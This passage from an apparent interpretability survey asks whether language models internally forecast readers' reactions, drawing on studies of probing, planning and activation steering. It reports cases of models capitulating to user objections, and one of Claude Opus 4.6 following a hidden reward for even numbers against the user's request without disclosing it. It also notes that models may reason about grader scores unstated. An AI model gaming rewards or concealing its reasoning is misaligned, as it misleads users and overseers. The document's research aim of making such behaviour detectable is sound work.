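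The text baseline needs the most care. Activations can't add information to the text, but they can make the information in it easier to use. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to decrypting a document, which adds no information about the topic but makes the document useful to a reader. A probe can therefore beat a weak text classifier simply because the language model is better at extracting information from the text.

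The gain from Kirin's probe for correct answers depends heavily on the baseline. The probe's AUROC of 0.758 is 0.243 higher than that of simple surface features (0.515), but only 0.118 higher than that of a classifier based on word frequencies (0.641). A language model trained to read the same text did about as well as the probe.

Probes tend to make modest gains over a reasonable baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), text classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for another, and adding a probe's score raised each by about 0.04. Jung and colleagues gave their text classifiers exactly the words that the story-writing models had produced so far. Activations improved average precision, a measure of ranking quality, by 0.04 to 0.09 for predicting the next event. Jung and colleagues caution that a different way of representing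 the text might close the gap.

A test set with misleading wording can sharpen the comparison. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests whose surface cues pointed to the wrong capability. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the correct capability 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings. An equivalent test for reader reactions would use replies that sound kind but anger the reader, such as cheerful encouragement to a founder who asked for hard numbers.

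### Why a null result is weak evidence

The model may have an estimate of S1 even if the gain is zero. It has to compute that estimate from the text, and a good enough text baseline can compute the same one. The activations would then add nothing to the baseline's predictions, even if the model's estimate were accurate and the model used it to write the reply.

Including P_U in the baseline creates a similar problem. If the model predicts "ok, thanks" by first estimating that the founder will be deflated, its forecast of U already reflects S1, and the test subtracts the effect it is meant to measure. A positive gain is still informative, but a null result may only mean that the baseline was strong.

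A null result can also come from a faulty probe. When Han and colleagues tried to repeat their puzzle experiment with a different type of probe, only 2 of 12 probes for the next name in Qwen3.5-4B reduced their error on the training data. The researchers treated this as a failure of the probes rather than evidence that the model lacked the information.

They also measured how weak a signal their original probe could detect. They added a vector for the correct answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activations at different strengths and retrained the probe each time. Its accuracy for the final answer was 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% with nothing added. Given the original result, even a signal at a thirtieth of full strength is therefore unlikely if the model stores the answer along that direction. If the model uses another direction, the probe could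 miss a much stronger signal.

A study of readers could plant a "deflated" vector in the same way before it reports that a model doesn't predict deflation.

### Control tasks and held-out topics

A probe can also get a good score by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

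selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have done nearly as well by memorizing.

Researchers could randomly label each user "pleased" or "displeased" and attach that label to all of the user's exchanges. A reaction probe that learns these labels is identifying users, perhaps from their topics or writing style. For probes applied partway through a response, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a control that gives every state at the same position the same random label, which shows how much a probe can gain from position alone.

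*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for being unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity.

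A separate safeguard is to test the probe on topics absent from its training data. If most founders in the training data get bad news, the probe can learn to predict disappointment whenever the text is about a business plan. It would then score well on business plans but poorly on, say, medical questions or poetry.

The online research report *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, for example, fitted a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers, as measured by the model's choices between pairs of tasks. On new tasks from topics it was trained on, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured preferences at r = 0.86. When the probe was trained on 11 topics and tested on the twelfth, the correlation was still 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a text-embedding baseline.

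The report then kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences with system prompts such as "You hate cheese". On tasks related to the prompt, changes in the probe's output correlated with changes in the model's choices at r = 0.95. Changing preferences while keeping the tasks fixed resembles giving the same response to different readers, although here the preferences are the model's own. The probe failed for a sadistic persona that reversed the model's usual preferences (r = −0.16), so even a probe that works on new topics may fail on unusual readers.

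### The missing capitulation direction

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026) shows how a convincing probe result can disappear under these checks. Aamir and Bin Adil studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Capitulation is part of A, but the same checks apply to probes for S1.

Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions, then answered again after one of four objections. Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%. Qwen switched most often after "Are you sure?" (49.7%, compared with 37.7% when the user was upset). Llama switched less often after "Are you sure?" (37.8%) than when the user was upset (52.4%). A dataset with only one kind of objection could therefore give a misleading picture of either model.

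The researchers looked for a direction in the activations at the last token before the second answer:

1. For each question with both outcomes, they subtracted the average activations when the model kept its answer from the average when it switched. They then averaged these differences over questions, so that a question's topic couldn't produce the result.
2. They tested the direction on questions that they had left out when computing it. Different conversations about the same question are nearly identical, so leaving out single conversations would not have been enough.
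3. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
4. They ran the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, whether the prompt contained an objection at all. This is called a positive control.
5. They set the pass mark in advance. The AUROC had to be at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

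| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the training questions | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Tested on left-out questions (best layer) | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. Qwen's score is slightly above the threshold for shuffled labels, but it is the highest score from 28 layers, so luck may account for some of it.

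An earlier pilot with Qwen, which used 52 conversations about 13 questions, had looked much better. The direction scored 0.814 on the data used to compute it, but 0.53 on left-out questions. Each activation vector in Qwen has 1,536 numbers, about 30 for every conversation in the pilot. With so few examples for vectors of that size, the difference between two averages can separate almost any labels, including random ones. Data on readers' private reactions are expensive to collect, so reaction probes are likely to face the same problem.

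Aamir and Bin Adil don't conclude that the models lack any representation of capitulation. Their result covers linear directions at one token in two very small models, and Genadi and colleagues had more success with individual attention heads in somewhat larger ones. The positive control is also an easy test, because a prompt with an objection is longer and formatted differently. It shows that the procedure can find an obvious difference, but not that it would find a subtle one. Planting signals of different strengths, as Han and colleagues did, would have been more informative.

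### Has anyone run the full test?

A convincing study would measure readers' reactions separately from their messages and record the model's activations before either was available. It would include enough cases where reaction and message conflict, and it would show a gain over a strong text baseline. No published study seems to meet all of these conditions.

The closest studies each lack something essential. Jaipersaud and colleagues probed activations, but their persuasion probe mostly detects decisions that are already in the text. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether models can write a plausible reaction (U). Jin and colleagues collected private reactions alongside messages, but asked models to guess the reactions in words. Probing activations for those private reactions at the end of each response would meet most of the conditions, although the model would usually be reading another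 model's response instead of its own.

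## Testing by intervention whether a predicted reaction affects the response

Even a probe that passed the incremental test wouldn't show that the model uses its information about the reader's reaction when it writes. Three claims about S1 need separate evidence, and each is stronger than the one before:

1. A researcher can decode an estimate of S1 from the model's activations.
2. Changing that estimate changes the response.
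3. The model chooses the response because of the reaction it expects.

Suppose an assistant's estimate that the founder will be deflated makes it more likely to write "unfortunately". Changing the estimate would then change the response, but the assistant could be writing the word out of habit, regardless of how it affects the founder. An assistant that chooses its words for the expected reaction would write whatever it expects to spare this reader's feelings, and would choose different words for a reader who can't stand sympathy.

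Sion similarly distinguishes information about the future, the computation that produces it, and its causal influence on a choice. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the next. A choice also requires alternatives, so an assistant that picks courteous criticism for its effect should have some estimate of how the founder would take the blunt criticism it doesn't write.

In one test with Sion's symbolic worlds, a probe for a path the model had rejected could get the right answer by elimination, using only information about which path the model had chosen. A later test used pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice but a different one of the two rejected paths led onwards, so a probe that relied on the model's choice could be right at most half the time. The actual probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not reliably better than half, even though the checks on the method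 had worked. The information might still exist in another form, but estimates of how readers would react to unwritten replies may be just as hard to find.

### Planning a word in advance

The most developed tests of this kind concern words that a model is going to write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that does both of the following:

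- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write that word more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write a context that the word fits into.

For example, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It has to write "an" first, so it needs the later word to choose the article. By contrast, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But this isn't backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

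Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word is not enough to show that a model planned it. A probe can perfectly predict the output of a model that always writes the same token, even though that model does no planning.

The study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was required. To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's MLP modules using features, few of which are active at once. Features for words like "accountant" were already active at "is", before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at writing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect where "a" was right.

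Two controls support this interpretation. Multiplying random features didn't help, so a large disturbance alone can't explain the improvement. The effect was also much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" feature promotes "an" mostly indirectly, through later steps.

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models therefore planned which rhyme to use but hardly adjusted the words before it to fit.

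Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separate two things that a probe can't tell apart. A planning-compatible representation is a place in the model where a probe can decode the coming rhyme unusually well. A causally active planning site is a place where replacing the activations with those from a different couplet changes the rhyme. They examined the line break between the two lines:

| Model | Can a probe decode the rhyme at the line break? | How often does replacing the activations there change the rhyme? |
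|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Up to 63% of the time |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

Qwen and Llama kept relying on the last word of the first line instead. Someone who had run only the probes would have concluded that all three models worked the same way.

Some models can rhyme without any such plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe Gemma-2-2B as improvising when it completed a couplet with "a crunchy habit", because its features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word.

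In ordinary text, models seem to represent upcoming text only a short way ahead. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead about as well as guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar decline over eight tokens in most chains of reasoning. A reader's reaction usually comes much later, but it may be easier to predict than an exact word because it depends on the general meaning of the reply.

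### From a planned word to an expected reaction

Hanna and Ameisen's definition doesn't transfer neatly to readers.

The forward condition has no direct counterpart because a model writes "accountant" itself, while the founder's reaction happens outside the text. An estimate of S1 can affect that reaction only through the response, so the two conditions become the same. Researchers could restore the forward condition by having the model write the user's turn as well, but they would then be testing U.

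It is also harder to judge whether a response suits a reaction. Grammar determines that "an" fits "accountant", but we can only learn from readers whether a reply leaves them contented, and they often disagree.

The biggest difference between a planned word and an expected reaction is that the model writes towards the word but may write to avoid the reaction. Strengthening "accountant" makes the model write text that leads to that word. Strengthening "the founder will be deflated" could make the reply more deflating if the expected reaction serves as a goal, or gentler if it serves as a warning. An assistant that tries to be considerate would therefore fail an unchanged version of Hanna and Ameisen's test.

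### Editing activations in words

To run a test like this, researchers need a way to change what a model expects without telling it what to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that comes close. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

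- The verbalizer takes a single activation vector and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recreate the vector.

Training rewards the pair for making the recreated vector ĥ close to the original h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Before the main training, both parts learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave them a readable style and an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

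A researcher can then edit the description and run both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two vectors, Δ, becomes a steering vector:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit and related words to a mouse and words related to it, and the rhyme changed about half the time. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

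Their next experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number.

The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of that line and replaced "reward" with "penalty". This changed only the consequence that the descriptions gave for an even answer. Adding the resulting vector at that one token made Opus much more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked. A random vector had less effect.

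However, the share of even answers depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that the result doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

The expected score in this experiment is a form of R, not a predicted reader reaction. The prompt states the rule, so the model doesn't have to predict anything about a person. It could even treat the rule as another instruction, without estimating any answer's score. The reader's reaction would probably conflict with the score, since someone who asks for an odd number and gets 42 is likely to be puzzled or annoyed.

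Adding a person to the prompt wouldn't be enough to fix this. If the system prompt said that the user considers even numbers unlucky, changing "unlucky" to "lucky" would change S0. To change S1, the edit has to alter how the model expects the user to feel after reading the answer.

The descriptions have also suggested that models sometimes reason about how a grader will score their work without writing any of that reasoning down.

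### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in verbalizers' descriptions against the text the activations came from. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share hardly changed during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description cited a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that appeared at several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true.

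These checks cover only claims about the text, which can't confirm whether the model expected the founder to be crushed. If a description invented this expectation, the mistake would be easy to miss because it would fit the theme of a critical reply. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer the founder's reaction from what the activation contains about the plan and the criticism, even if the model under study had not.

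The descriptions may also lean towards U because the prompt for the initial summaries asked what a model would use to predict the next text. At the end of a reply, the next text is the user's message.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar problem measuring whether a model believed it was being tested. They made the test scenarios more realistic, which should weaken that belief, and checked that the descriptions mentioned testing less often. Researchers could do the same with reactions by giving the founder and the doubtful investor the same reply and checking that the descriptions mention disappointment less often for the investor.

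### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, mostly words. It takes less compute to use, and its output is less likely to include made-up details.

For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation at one token affects the model's final layer at that token and at all later ones. They averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

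J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The list comes from multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual step for turning final activations into word scores. The words at the top are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Each word also has a direction in the activations, so researchers can swap one word's direction for another's and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. After the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

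The lens could help with S1 because it needs no labels from readers, so it avoids the risk of training on labels that actually describe U. If "disappointed" rose in the list as soon as the assistant began to criticize the plan, it would be a candidate for the reaction the model expects from the founder. Researchers could then swap it for "relieved" and let the reply continue.

However, the list doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Disappointed" might refer to the founder, the investors or the assistant, or it might be a word the assistant is about to write. While the model was still reading messages from bereaved users, words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared in the lens, more strongly in the finished assistant than in its pretrained version. The researchers interpret these words as the assistant's own reaction. The average in J_ℓ also includes all later tokens, whoever writes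 them, so a word could rank highly because the model expects the user to say it.

Models do some things without using these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An assistant might soften bad news just as automatically. If so, swapping "disappointed" for "relieved" might not change the reply, even if the model uses an estimate of the founder's reaction elsewhere.

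### The decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would change the reaction the model predicts while keeping the predicted message the same. The simplest way to keep the message the same is to state in the system prompt that users can respond only by pressing a button marked "Received". The founder's next message would then be the same whether the founder was delighted or disappointed.

The experiment would have four steps:

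1. Find a direction v for "the reader will be deflated", using exchanges in which reactions and messages conflict.
2. Remove any part of v that changes the model's forecast of U. If the columns of a matrix B are directions that affect this forecast, the remainder is v′ = v − BB⁺v, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B. To check the result, compare the forecast after the same fixed reply with and without steering.
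3. Add v′ while the model is partway through its reply to the founder, for example just after "but", and let it finish.
4. Show the finished replies to new readers in the founder's position and ask them privately how they feel.

If the model uses its estimate to keep the founder's disappointment within limits, it should now write a gentler reply. Let s(a) be the chance that reply a deflates the founder, and let b be the amount that steering adds to the model's estimate. If the model normally accepts a chance of s*, it will now look for a reply with s(a) + b = s*, so

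s(a) = s* − b

With s* = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the new reply should deflate only half of the readers. Similarly, warming a thermostat's sensor makes the room colder, because the thermostat corrects for heat that isn't in the room.

This prediction assumes that the model aims for a certain level of expected deflation. A model that always picks the reply with the lowest expected deflation would still pick the same one, because adding b to every reply's estimate leaves their order the same. Researchers should therefore also change the estimate for one reply alone. They could show the model a blunt draft and a courteous draft, lower the expected deflation at the end of the blunt one, and ask which to send. A model that compares reactions should choose the blunt draft more often. Its answer to a different question, such as which draft is more accurate, shouldn't change.

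The model might soften its tone whenever it expects displeasure, so gentler wording doesn't prove that the expected reaction guides its choice of response. The example of the founder rehearsing for a skeptical panel can separate these two explanations, because the founder wants objections and gentler wording would make the rehearsal worse. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when researchers steer the model towards "the reader will be displeased" and hold the forecast of U fixed.

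| What the direction represents | Reply to the proud founder | Reply to the founder who wants objections |
|---|---|---|
| Information the model doesn't use | No change | No change |
| S0: the reader is already displeased | Apologizes or consoles | Apologizes or consoles |
| A: the reply will be harsh | Harsher | Harsher |
| U: the reader will write a complaint | No change | No change |
| R: the reply will get a low score | Whatever usually raises scores | The same changes |
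| S1, with a habit of softening | Gentler | Gentler |
| S1, used to choose the reply | Gentler | More objections |

Only the last row would support the claim that the model chooses its response because of the reaction it expects. As with approval probes, the test should include readers who ask for objections but have shown earlier in the conversation that they resent them.

Existing experiments that steer sycophancy don't settle the question, because they mainly test A.

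### How steering could mislead

A steered assistant may stop criticizing the business plan because steering has made its output incoherent, which shouldn't count as tact. Nainani and colleagues put such cases in a "can't say" category and exclude them from their counts. A study of reactions should do the same, and it should compare the effect of v′ with that of random vectors of equal size.

A vector can also promote certain words directly. A "deflated" vector might make "sorry" more likely in any text, even a reply about train times. Hanna and Ameisen's method of freezing the other features would help to detect this. Another check is to steer the model while it writes something that no reader will see, such as a private list of the plan's costs. The expected reaction shouldn't matter there, so any apologies would come from the vector's direct effect on word choice.

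Steering with the emotion vectors for "the other speaker" could also change S0 and S1 together.

When steering has no effect, the researcher may have intervened at the wrong position in the text. Replacing activations at the line break had no effect in Qwen3-32B, although the same change at the last word of the first line was effective. The layer matters too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break instead of adding a vector to it, the rhyme changed in Claude Haiku 3.5, where earlier work had already located the relevant layer, but not in Opus 4.6.

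The model can also undo the change, because the founder's message and the criticism are still in the text, and attention can use them at every new token to compute the original estimate again. The Jacobian lens paper usually applies its swaps at every token for this reason. But steering at every token also makes the vector more likely to affect the wording directly.

### Models to try first

A negative result would be more convincing if the same method had already worked on a model known to use predictions of the reader's reaction. Several models from 2026 could serve as positive controls, though none is ideal.

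The best existing candidate for this test is the assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a version of Qwen3-8B. It writes a draft that the user doesn't see, then writes out a prediction of the user's reply. If a classifier judges the predicted reply to be dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and repeats the process, up to a set limit. Training made the predictions more accurate, and revision helped more when the predictions were more accurate. The assistant's accuracy on math problems was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

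In this model, the forecast affects the response, because changing the predicted reply from thanks to a complaint triggers a revision. A researcher would look for the forecast in the activations at the end of the draft, before the model has written it out. The study also includes a version trained to go through the same steps without learning from users' replies, which would make a good comparison. If a method can't find a stronger forecast in the fully trained model than in this version, then its failure to find one in an ordinary assistant means little. However, the model might work out its prediction only while writing it out. The prediction is also a message, so success would show that the method can find U.

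*Mind2Dialogue* offers a weaker control. Its models learned from answers by a teacher that could see a simulated user's beliefs, goals and mood. This training improved their ability to follow users' preferences by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points. But the teacher saw the user's state from before each answer, so the training encourages a model to infer S0 but doesn't require it to forecast how the answer will change that state.

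Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used a simulated user's reactions as a reward. The simulated user produced a visible message and a label that the assistant never saw, such as "confirm" or "challenge the solution". The label counted for or against the assistant's previous action. Compared with training on final outcomes alone, this raised average success on a set of customer-service tasks by 5.9 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 10.2 points for one with 14 billion. Learning what makes users object could help these models get more reward, but the training did not require them to predict the reaction. If a method found a stronger estimate of the user's reaction in these models than in those trained on outcomes alone, that would suggest that rewarding good reactions is enough to produce such an estimate.

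A better control would contain a forecast of S1 that the model doesn't write down. Researchers could build one by adapting a technique from the work on the Jacobian lens. In that work, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. It then behaved more honestly in uninterrupted tasks. On a test about admitting to a made-up software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, so the training had worked mainly through those directions.

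To adapt this method to readers, researchers would interrupt a model partway through its replies, ask it how the reader will feel at the end, and train its answers to match what readers privately reported. They would then look for the same forecast when the model replies without interruption, and test whether changing the forecast changes the wording of the reply.
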